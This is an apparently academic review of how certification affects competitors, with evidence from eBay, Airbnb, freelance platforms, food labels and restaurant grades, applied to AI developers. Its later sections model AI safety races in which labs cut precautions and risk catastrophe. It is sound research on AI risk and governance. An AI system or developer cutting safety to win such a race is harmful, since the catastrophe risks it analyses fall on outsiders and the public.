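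The researchers also compared the prices of identical new items before and after the change. Over three months, prices rose by 2.7 per cent of the product's average price for sellers who had no badge under either set of rules. They rose by about 5.4 per cent for sellers who kept a badge and fell by about 0.6 per cent for those who lost one. This matches the pattern in the table of thresholds, with gains at both ends and a loss in the middle. But eBay also began to promote Top Rated Sellers in its search results and gave them a discount on fees, so buyers' beliefs may not explain all of the differences.

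The theory also predicts that a harder badge gives the best and worst sellers more reason to enter the market and mid-range sellers less. The best gain from a more exclusive badge, and the worst gain because the sellers without one, with whom buyers group them, are now better on average. Hui and colleagues measured quality as the share of all a seller's transactions that ended in positive feedback, so a transaction with no feedback lowered the score. After the change, the distribution of quality among new sellers had "fatter tails", meaning that more of them were very good or very bad. Only the improvement in the top fifth was statistically significant. The results for the bottom of the range were in the predicted direction but could have been chance, so the evidence that a harder badge attracts bad sellers is weaker than the evidence that it attracts good ones.

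More sellers entered where the new badge led to a larger drop in the share of sellers with a badge. A 10 per cent larger drop went with 1.2 per cent more entrants in the first three months. This effect disappeared after half a year, but entrants' higher average quality lasted through the first year. The exact size of the entry effect deserves little weight, because an earlier draft, *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (2018), put it at 3 per cent. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2023) still find support for the model in the published version.

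Among existing sellers, those who lost the badge and won it back within three months improved most clearly. Sellers who had kept a badge throughout also improved later in the year. Sellers without a badge before or after the change, the largest group, showed no significant improvement at any point. They still received better prices because buyers thought better of them.

A badge may also be worth more to its holder when few others have one. *Market structure, reputation, and the value of quality certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) compared nearly identical listings on eBay's British site. The Top Rated badge raised demand more in categories with few other certified sellers, in more competitive markets, and for sellers with short track records. Differences in average quality alone would not predict the effect of rarity, because if quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, certified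 firms average 50 points higher than uncertified ones at every threshold. A rare badge may attract more attention, or there may be fewer excellent sellers than an even spread assumes.

### Badges that helped other sellers

A certificate can also raise buyers' opinion of uncertified products sold alongside certified ones. The best evidence is a 27-day experiment on a large online marketplace for freelance work, reported in Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht's *One Badge, Many Winners*. The platform randomly divided 598,772 users into two groups. One group saw a badge on services that an algorithm had chosen for quality, and the other saw the same services without it. Showing the badge raised orders for the services that carried it by 40.6 per cent and orders for other services by 2.2 per cent. The other services accounted for two thirds of the extra orders because there were so many more of them.

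The design avoids much of the interference that spoils comparisons between certified and uncertified sellers, because both groups of users saw the same sellers. Users who had seen a badge in one category later bought more in categories where they had seen none, which helps explain the gain and suggests that the badge had improved their opinion of the whole platform. Services directly beside one with a badge still lost orders, and those at a similar price had no significant gain. Close competitors therefore fared worse than distant ones, as they did on Airbnb.

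Only about 1.2 per cent of services qualified for a badge, so not having one meant very little. If the top 1.2 per cent of firms in the example received a certificate, the average of the others would fall only from 50 to 49.4. Even a small rise in trust in the whole market could offset that drop. The experiment was too short to show how sellers would respond, and an algorithm's recommendation is a weaker form of certification than an inspection.

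Trust can also spread between products of the same brand. *Three Essays on Spillover Effects of Product Certifications on Non-Certified Bystander Products* (Wulf, 2018) reports experiments on brands that certify only some of their products. The certificate improved people's opinion of the brand and, as a result, of its uncertified products. But people also compared the uncertified products with the higher standard set by the certified one, and some wondered why the brand had not certified everything.

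That suspicion depended on who seemed responsible for the choice. It arose with organic labels, where people thought the brand could decide which products to certify. It largely disappeared with marks from consumer testing organisations, which choose for themselves what to test. Uncertified products therefore did worse beside an organic label than beside a test mark.

### What business buyers of AI could infer

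If only a few AI developers can apply for a safety certificate, the lack of one should lower a buyer's valuation of a firm much more when the buyer knows the firm could have applied. In the earlier example with a fee of 10, suppose that one developer in ten is eligible, regardless of quality. A buyer who knows which developers are eligible should value an uncertified firm at 10 if it is eligible and at 50 if it is not. A buyer who does not know should value any uncertified firm at about 49, because nearly all of them could not apply.

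A certifier could therefore change the spillover by publishing a list of the developers allowed to apply, without changing its standard. Without the list, eligible firms of quality below about 59 would do better to stay silent, because they could pass for ineligible. The list would lower that threshold to 20. It would put pressure on large developers that stay out and protect small ones from unfair suspicion.

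Suppose a future certification scheme were open to every large American developer and Microsoft did not join. A bank choosing an AI supplier would have some reason to ask why, although Microsoft might only dislike the terms. The bank should conclude almost nothing from the lack of a certificate at a start-up that could not afford the assessment, or at DeepSeek if the scheme excluded foreign firms.

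Buyers may not be so careful. If the contrast effect works on them as it seems to have worked on some Airbnb guests, a start-up could lose a contract because its proposal is next to one from a certified rival. Business buyers do respond to badges, even though they have more time to investigate than holidaymakers. In the freelance experiment, orders from self-described business users rose by about 8.5 per cent more than those from personal users.

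The conditions that softened the loss on Airbnb suggest that the most exposed developer is a new company with no record that sells nearly the same service as a certified rival. A developer that has published detailed results from outside testers is less exposed because it has another signal to offer buyers. So is one that sells a model for customers to run on their own servers, because that is harder to compare with a certified chatbot that runs only on its maker's servers. If the eBay results of Elfenbein and colleagues carry over, the new company is also the kind of firm that would gain most from a certificate of its own.

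A second, easier certificate could help such companies. Hui, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, studied an online marketplace that added a middle tier, which was less demanding than the top tier and depended less on a seller's history. Demand for good young sellers rose, and these sellers became more likely to reach the top tier eventually. But some established sellers reduced their effort and settled for the middle tier. A new tier would also hurt firms that could not reach it. If the main threshold is 70 and the certifier adds a second one at 40, buyers value firms between the two at 55 instead of 35, but they value firms below 40 at 20 instead of 35.

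Developers that certify only some of their models choose which ones to submit, so they face the suspicion that Wulf found with organic labels. A buyer of an older or specialised model might trust it more because the company's flagship is certified, or might wonder what the company did not want examined. If the assessor chose the models, buyers would have much less reason for suspicion.

All of this assumes that buyers will pay for the quality the certificate covers, which is the fourth premise of unravelling and may be the weakest for AI. A bank cares whether a developer could leak its customers' data, but it has much less reason to care whether thieves could steal the developer's model and use it to attack someone else. So the bank might correctly conclude that an uncertified developer protects its models poorly, and still pay that developer as much as it would pay a certified one.

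## Whether uncertified competitors raise or lower their quality

When a rival's certificate lowers the price of an uncertified product, its maker can improve the product enough to earn a certificate too, or accept the lower price and spend less on quality. Economic models support both responses. In practice, the clearest improvements came from schemes that labelled or graded every firm, whether or not the firm agreed.

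### Why an uncertified firm might improve

Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay one dollar per point of expected quality. A certificate requires a quality of at least 70 and costs $10 per unit sold, and firms can raise their quality for $2 per point per unit. Every firm between about 48 and 70 then improves to 70 and gets a certificate. Buyers pay about $79 for a certified product and $24 for any other, a difference of $55. A firm at 48 spends $44 on quality and $10 on the certificate, a total of $54, to earn that difference.

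Firms below 48 don't change their quality. Reaching 70 would cost them more than the certificate would earn, and a smaller improvement would earn nothing because buyers would still see only an uncertified product. The market average rises from 50 to just 52.5, and all of the improvement comes from firms that end up certified. The result was similar when eBay made its badge harder to earn, with the clearest improvement coming from sellers who lost the badge and soon regained it.

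A published standard can also help firms that never apply for certification. It describes careful practice, so a small AI developer could copy the required tests without paying for an assessment. Copying makes improvement cheaper, but the developer has no way to prove that it has improved, so it needs some reason to improve other than being able to charge more.

### Why it might cut quality instead

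When buyers can't see quality, a firm earns little by improving it, with or without certificates. Certification can therefore lower an uncertified firm's quality only by removing something that was keeping it up, such as careful customers. If they leave for certified rivals, the customers who stay may care mostly about price.

Certificates can also give a firm a reason to differ from its rivals. Bonroy and Constantatos describe a market with two firms whose products differ in quality but cost the same to make. Without a label, buyers can't tell the products apart, and a price war drives both prices down to cost. With a label, the better firm charges more to buyers who value quality and leaves the others to its rival, so both firms make a profit.

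Bonroy and Constantatos treat both firms' quality as fixed, but their price formulas imply what quality the lower-quality firm would choose if it could. In the table, the better product has a quality of 100, production costs nothing, and buyers' willingness to pay is spread evenly from zero to one dollar per point of quality.

| Quality of the lower product | Its price | Price of the better product | Lower firm's profit per potential buyer |
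|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 90 | $2.90 | $6.45 | $0.94 |
| 57 | $7.15 | $25.07 | $2.08 |
| 20 | $4.21 | $42.11 | $1.11 |

The lower-quality firm earns the most at a quality of about 57, even though extra quality would cost it nothing. A firm that started at 90 could more than double its profit by lowering its quality, because both firms can charge more when their products are further apart. The table is calculated for buyers who know the exact quality of both products. Buyers learn less from a pass/fail certificate, so it would separate the firms less precisely.

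Firms with identical costs also choose different quality levels when quality is expensive to provide. In a version of the model that Bonroy and Constantatos take from Motta (1993), the cost of quality rises with its square, and the two firms choose qualities of 0.253 and 0.048. Whether the lower-quality firm has reduced its quality depends on where it started. If buyers could not see quality before, both firms had reason to offer the minimum, so making quality visible raises one firm's quality without lowering the other's. A firm that had been careful out of habit or conviction is more likely to lower its quality.

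The cost of certification can also cause quality to decline. Bonroy and Constantatos report work by Fulton and Giannakas (2004) in which a fee on each certified unit makes high quality less profitable. Some producers switch to low quality, and the extra supply lowers the price of low-quality goods. A careful AI start-up that cannot afford an audit might similarly stop paying for precautions it can't prove it takes.

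### A minimum standard compared with a voluntary label

A minimum quality standard bans every product below a set level. Uri Ronnen showed in 1991 that, in a market with two firms, such a standard can raise the quality of both. The standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which makes their products more similar and intensifies price competition. The higher-quality firm then raises its own quality to restore some of the difference.

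In Motta's version of the model, a minimum quality standard of 0.07 raises the lower-quality firm from 0.048 to 0.07, and the higher-quality firm also improves slightly, from 0.253 to about 0.257. A stricter minimum of 0.10 would backfire, because the lower-quality firm would lose money and leave the market.

A voluntary label puts less pressure on firms than a compulsory standard because they can refuse the label and keep selling. Heyes and Maxwell (2004), whose model Bonroy and Constantatos review, compared the two policies at the same level of quality. Suppose certified products sell for $85 and uncertified ones for $35, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 70. A firm would spend up to $50 per unit to qualify for the label. If the same threshold were compulsory, it would spend up to $85, because otherwise it would have nothing to sell. More firms comply with the compulsory standard,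 but firms that cannot meet it for $85 per unit close, and some of their products may have been worth having.

Minimum standards and certification can also work against each other. In a model by Bottega and De Freitas (2009), a minimum standard improves the basic product, and some buyers switch to it from the certified one. A legal minimum for AI safety could similarly reduce demand for a certificate with a higher threshold, even as it improved the practices of the least careful developers.

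### A model of two AI developers

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, apply these ideas to two AI providers whose users cannot easily judge how reliable a model is. The model has three stages:

1. Each firm chooses a basic or a reliable AI model. The reliable one costs F to develop and c more per user to run. It makes fewer errors, which is worth v to each user, but it is slower or less convenient, which costs each user ℓ.
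2. A firm with the reliable model decides how much certification to buy. An amount x costs kx²/2 and raises the share of users who understand the difference in quality from λ₀ to λ = λ₀ + ρx.
3. The firms set prices, and every user picks one of them. Users also have personal preferences between the firms, and t measures how strong these are.

All users notice the reliable model's inconvenience ℓ, but only the share λ who understand the certificate also count its benefit v. On average, the reliable model is therefore worth Δ = λv − ℓ more to users than the basic one. If only one firm offers it, that firm's market share is (3t + Δ − c)/6t, and its profit before certification and development costs is (3t + Δ − c)²/18t.

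If both firms offer the basic model, each earns t/2. The first firm to upgrade chooses the most profitable amount of certification and gains kB²/2D − t/2 before development costs, where B = 3t − c − ℓ + λ₀v and D = 9tk − (ρv)². It upgrades if the development cost F is smaller than this gain.

The formulas for prices, certification and welfare follow from the assumptions, but the case in which both firms upgrade contains a mistake. Zhang and colleagues assume that neither firm would then buy certification, since it would not change relative demand. But under their demand equation, each firm could still win customers by certifying slightly more than its rival. Each therefore buys ρv/3k of certification at a cost of (ρv)²/18k, and the effects on demand cancel out. This makes upgrading less attractive to the second firm than they report.

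Invented values illustrate the size of these effects. Suppose t is $10, v is $40, ℓ is $3, c is $5, ρ is 0.05 and k is 0.4, and 40 per cent of users understand the difference in quality without certification. Before either firm upgrades, each charges $10 and earns $5 per user in the market. If one firm upgrades, its certificate raises the informed share to 52 per cent, and the firm serves 71 per cent of users at $19.25 each. The basic firm has to cut its price to $5.75, and its profit falls by two thirds.

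With the mistake corrected, the next table gives the highest development cost per user in the market at which firms would upgrade. The last column gives the highest cost at which one upgrade would still benefit society.

| Users who understand without certification | Both firms upgrade | At least one upgrades | One upgrade benefits society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.6 | $0.6 | $17.3 |
| 40% | $2.8 | $4.0 | $21.2 |
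| 60% | $4.1 | $8.2 | $24.8 |

With 40 per cent of buyers informed and a development cost of $3.50, one firm upgrades and the other does not, even though it loses most of its profit. The second firm would gain less by upgrading because the two would then offer similar products and compete harder on price. Lost sales are therefore not enough to make an uncertified firm improve.

If development costs $10 per user, neither firm upgrades, although society would be better off if one did. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. It arises because everyone who uses the reliable model benefits from its accuracy, but only users who understand the difference will pay for it. An upgrade becomes more likely as the share of informed users grows, but in this example the trap still covers a wide range of development costs even when 60 per cent of users are informed.

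A minimum standard would force both firms to upgrade, which benefits society if v − ℓ − c is greater than 2F or, with these values, if the development cost is below $16. But Zhang and colleagues assume that both firms stay in business, and two firms with the reliable model would earn only $5 each before paying for development. If development cost more than that, at least one would have to leave the market. Liability for errors makes the basic model more expensive to supply whether or not users understand certificates. If it added $3 per user to the cost of the basic model, the first firm would upgrade at a development cost of up to $5.5 instead of $4.0.

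The model cannot show an uncertified firm getting worse, because the basic option is already the lowest quality available. Users who don't understand certificates also draw no conclusion from a missing one, unlike the buyers in the unravelling argument. In the model, certificates are always accurate and users receive all the benefits of reliability. This last assumption fits AI safety poorly, since customers have little reason to pay for protecting outsiders, so the trap would probably be wider for safety than for reliability.

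### Chile's food warnings

In June 2016 Chile began requiring warning labels on packaged foods that exceeded set limits for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The warnings mark products that fail a standard, so a product without one is roughly comparable to a certified product. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied 94 breakfast cereals, using purchases by 524,000 regular Walmart customers and nutrition data from before and after the law.

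Sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26.4 per cent relative to those without one, but the size of the fall depended on what buyers had believed. Cereals that people had wrongly thought were low in calories suffered a lasting loss of about 40 per cent. Cereals already known to be high in calories lost some sales at first but recovered within about six months. If AI buyers behave similarly, a bad assessment would most hurt developers with good reputations.

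Many producers changed their recipes. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were below it by 2018, eight of them only just. Nine of the 27 above the sugar limit moved below it. The average sugar content of cereals, weighted by earlier sales, fell by 11.5 per cent, and the average calorie content fell by 2.8 per cent. The study had no comparison country without labels, so other trends may explain part of the fall. But a general trend towards healthier food would not explain why so many recipes ended up just under the limits.

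Although the label was compulsory, most of the cereals above a limit stayed above it, and those that started close to it were more likely to drop below it. *Food Labeling Policies*, by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, extended the analysis to other foods and found that how much producers reformulated varied widely between categories, which is consistent with differences in the cost of reformulating.

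The changes in recipes accounted for much of the benefit. Barahona and colleagues estimated that the labels would have been worth $0.27 a year to the average cereal buyer if producers had not responded, and were worth $0.46 once producers changed prices and recipes. The sugar limit that would help consumers most was 16.5 grams per 100 grams if producers did nothing, but 8.5 grams if they could reformulate, because a stricter limit pushed them to remove more sugar.

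These estimates assume that producers can replace sugar without changing the taste. The equivalent for AI would be a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests without ever interfering with legitimate ones. Where safeguards interfere with legitimate requests, a stricter threshold could instead lead more developers to give up on the certificate.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County had long inspected its restaurants, but in January 1998 it began giving them cards showing the result, usually an A, B or C, to display in their windows. Display was compulsory in some cities and voluntary in others, although most eventually made it compulsory. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Hygiene scores rose by 5.3 per cent where display was compulsory and by 3.9 per cent where it was voluntary.

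Customers also responded to the cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent for restaurants with an A and by 0.7 per cent for those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent for those with a C. Where display was voluntary, restaurants with an A gained 3.3 per cent, and those with lower grades did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers did not know display was voluntary, so a restaurant with a B could hide its card and appear not to have been inspected yet.

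Higher scores do not prove that kitchens were cleaner. After the grade cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, probably because inspectors overlooked small faults to avoid giving a B. To show that hygiene had improved, Jin and Leslie relied heavily on hospital records, in which admissions for foodborne illness appeared to fall by 20 per cent.

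That result has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected more years of data and found that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit Southern California before the grades began, and that illness fell across the region as the outbreak faded. The original method detected almost the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends, the effect disappeared.

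In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the fall was clear relative to central and northern California but not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, which would be a spillover, but the fading outbreak explains the pattern without one. Ho and colleagues also reported, in a working-paper version, that better research designs could miss even a substantial effect, so the grades might still have prevented some illness.

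Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Customers probably rewarded good grades, but without the hospital evidence it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from lenient inspectors. Grades can also be unreliable because inspectors differ too much from one another. Ho (2012) found this in New York in *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions.

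### Labels that firms cannot refuse

Chile's producers could not refuse the warning labels, and restaurants in Los Angeles could not refuse an inspection or a grade. In cities where restaurants could choose whether to display their grade cards, scores improved nearly three quarters as much as in cities where display was compulsory. This is limited evidence for voluntary schemes. Inspection and grading were still compulsory in those cities, and owners may have cleaned up early because they expected display to become compulsory too.

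Bederson, Jin and colleagues report in *Incomplete Disclosure* that after Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary restaurant grades in 2011, only 58 per cent of inspections led to a published grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to publish than the weaker ones. The researchers think some of the best restaurants stayed silent to show they did not need the grade. A voluntary scheme can therefore leave out excellent firms as well as poor ones, which makes the poor ones harder to spot.

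A third party can publish results without a firm's consent. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy fell by 12 per cent for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. Unlike eBay's badge, Yelp's prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants put pressure directly on them. It reduced intentions to buy by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to receive a second one.

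Large improvements across a market therefore seem to come mainly from labels that firms cannot refuse, although no study here compared a compulsory scheme with a fully voluntary one in the same market. The American coal-ash programme is a partial exception, but it had also recruited buyers for non-members' ash, which gave those firms a direct reason to change.

A voluntary certificate for AI developers would probably improve the practices of those already close to the threshold and do little for the rest. Outside testers could pressure some of the others by publishing results for any model the public can use, much as Yelp did for restaurants. They could not test a developer's internal security or unreleased models this way, so a developer can avoid a bad result in those areas by refusing to be assessed, unless the law or an important customer requires an assessment.

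### When an AI developer would compete on something else

In Zhang and colleagues' model, a firm has reason to upgrade only if the informed share of users multiplied by the value of reliability exceeds the extra running cost plus the inconvenience, or roughly λv > ℓ + c. With the values above, at least 20 per cent of users must understand the difference. If the safer model also refused many legitimate requests, raising the inconvenience from $3 to $11, the required share would double to 40 per cent. A developer whose customers mostly write fiction or casual code might never reach that share, and could do better by advertising fewer refusals.

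A developer's response also depends on how far it is from the threshold. If it needs only better records and a few more tests, it can qualify cheaply, like the maker of a cereal slightly over the sugar limit. But a developer that would have to rebuild its security or delay every release might prefer to spend the money on lower prices or faster answers. Small developers are more likely to be in this position because they have fewer users over whom to spread the cost.

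A developer also has less reason to seek a certificate once a strong rival has one. The rival will already have attracted many of the buyers who care most about safety, and a second certified product would have to compete with it on price. This would change if large customers refused to buy from uncertified suppliers.

A single company can also follow both strategies. In Bottega and De Freitas's model, a voluntary label leads a monopolist to sell a certified product alongside a basic one. An AI developer could similarly sell a certified service to banks and hospitals and a cheaper, faster or less restrictive one to everyone else.

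## Safety certificates in a race between AI developers

A developer that loses customers can usually win them back later with a better product or a lower price. Losing a race is harder to reverse, because the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. A safety test that costs little money can therefore badly hurt a developer's prospects if it delays a release by a month while a rival carries on.

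*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons why an AI developer might want to be first. The developer could keep its methods secret, secure scarce chips and researchers, and sign up customers who later find it inconvenient to switch. But the paper also points out that a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that in many markets followers do better. The race may also have no end, in which case developers compete indefinitely to stay ahead. If being first is worth little, certificates will work much as they do in ordinary competition over quality.

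### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of a safety race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The other teams never finish, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level: the winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

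A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss from the added risk of disaster if the team wins is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (complete safety). Extra teams lower the safety level because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own safety cuts.

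The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds danger here because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut precautions. The danger falls as μ rises, because cutting precautions becomes less able to make up for a gap in capability. Adding teams can then reduce the danger. If μ is 6 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

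*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms, using a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. More firms shift the industry's resources towards speed. Above a critical number, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to be worse off once someone has built it. If the cost of certification drove some small developers out of the race, the remaining developers could therefore become safer.

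### Two developers and one certificate

Armstrong and colleagues did not include certificates in their model, but fixing one developer's safety level has the same effect as a certificate. Suppose both developers know each other's capability, enmity is 0.5, and developer A leads developer B by 0.2.

Without a certificate, B can try to overtake A by cutting its precautions, so A has to cut its own to stay ahead. If A's safety level is s, B must lower its own to s − 0.2 to win, and its expected payoff from winning is also s − 0.2. B's expected payoff from letting A win is 0.5s. These payoffs are equal when s is 0.4, so B stops trying to overtake at that point. A wins with a safety level of 0.4, B's level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

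Now suppose a certificate holds A to a safety level of 0.5. B can win by staying just below 0.3, which is safer than its earlier 0.2. But the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent, because B now wins instead of A, which had been the more careful of the two. If the certificate instead requires a level above 0.6, the public is safer than it was without one, even though B still wins.

The certificate might also make A more capable by bringing it customers, staff or capital. The table also covers this possibility and the case where B starts ahead.

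| B's starting position | A's certified level | Capability A gains | B's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 behind | None | None | 0.2 | A | 60% |
| 0.2 behind | 0.5 | None | Rises to 0.3 | B | 70% |
| 0.2 behind | 0.9 | None | Rises to 0.7 | B | 30% |
| 0.2 behind | 0.9 | 0.3 | B gives up | A | 10% |
| 0.2 ahead | None | None | 0.4 | B | 60% |
| 0.2 ahead | 0.5 | None | Rises to 0.7 | B | 30% |
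| 0.2 ahead | 0.5 | 0.4 | Falls to 0.3 | B | 70% |

As long as B is trying to win, it chooses the highest safety level that still beats A's score. If the certificate slows A down overall, B can choose a higher safety level. If A gains more in capability than it gives up by taking precautions, B has to cut safety to keep up, until A is so far ahead that B does better to stop trying to win.

A leader has no reason to join a voluntary scheme if the certificate would make its rival win, so the scheme has to offer it something in return. But any reward that attracts A also makes A harder to beat, and a rival that can't get its own certificate may respond by taking less care over safety. A developer that is already behind is easier to recruit. With B ahead by 0.2, A's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.35 when it accepts a level of 0.5 with no reward, because B then wins more safely.

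### When rivals share the danger

In the Armstrong model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, several developers run powerful models at the same time, and an accident at any of them could ruin the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in this position. Each divides its computing power among serving customers, safety work, and research to make its models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also adds to a risk that all three share.

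Gan's numbers describe a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates. At full speed, the labs use 50 per cent of their computing power for research and 5 per cent for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a rule made every lab use 25 per cent for safety, the chance would fall to 53.6 per cent. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by raising research to 75 per cent, all the computing power they have left. Gan concludes that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

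The direction of this response is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The labs in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers during the race, so they lose nothing by moving all of that computing power into research, whereas a real developer needs the revenue.

Gan also asks what happens when only one lab holds back, which is closer to the situation of a certified developer among uncertified ones. Its rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But each rival's chance of winning also moves closer to even, so an extra month's lead improves its odds by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing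 down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is less. With four, the prize has to be more than eight times what each lab keeps for rivals to slow down.

The risk of disaster can itself lead AI developers to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety research catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

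A certification scheme could encourage either restraint or racing. In the model, faster progress in safety research favours restraint, so a scheme that produced useful research would help. A scheme that only made it less dangerous for capabilities to be a given distance ahead of safety could encourage both firms to race.

The two models also disagree about whether knowing more about rivals encourages restraint. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm could build a large lead before its rival noticed. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can react to each other, so a firm has less to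 gain from racing ahead if it knows its rival will notice. AI developers make such choices repeatedly, so the second model fits them better on this point. It suggests that audits could support restraint by revealing what developers have built but not yet released.

### A race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants play companies competing one against one in a simple race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research subjects, and analysed the choices of 338 of them in 172 pairs.

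In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. A Safe move took a player forward one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. Against a Safe opponent, for example, an Unsafe move earned 2.4 units and a Safe move earned 1. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

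From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that participants would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The other reported results come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to find patterns that are due to chance.

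The clearest pattern was that participants matched each other's choices. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was ahead was associated with 21 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe in one statistical model and 26 per cent lower odds in another. Only the second result was statistically significant, and narrowly (p = 0.048). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

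People playing for £2 are a poor stand-in for companies. A developer has lawyers, investors and employees who might resign, and its accidents can harm outsiders, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the winner. The participants also took risks that a more calculating player would have avoided. They chose Unsafe more than half the time at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, although the only equilibrium among the four strategies that the researchers modelled was to start Safe and then copy the opponent. Language models are not an easy substitute for human subjects, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that the models follow more extreme policies than people do in races of this kind.

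No player in the experiment had a certificate. The results still make it more plausible that one competitor's visible caution or recklessness spreads to others, but they can't show how strong the effect would be between firms.

### Why drug companies rarely race on safety

Pharmaceutical companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that firms in mature industries bear more of the consequences of their own failures. Regulators can fine them, courts can make them pay damages, customers can leave, and industry bodies can discipline them. Together these pressures keep firms from letting safety fall below a minimum level as they compete. This explanation rests on reasoning rather than a comparison of data across industries.

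They expect each pressure to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't see how safe a model is, and even developers and regulators have trouble measuring it. Outsiders bear much of the harm. Companies can move to another country to escape regulation. If one developer suddenly pulled far ahead, it might gain a decisive advantage before customers or courts could react.

Askell and colleagues describe the choice each developer faces as a game in which it can "cooperate" by keeping up its safety work or "defect" by cutting it. If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, a developer should cooperate when

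pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely when developers trust each other more, gain more from joint caution, lose less if the rival cheats, gain less from cheating themselves, and suffer more if everyone cheats.

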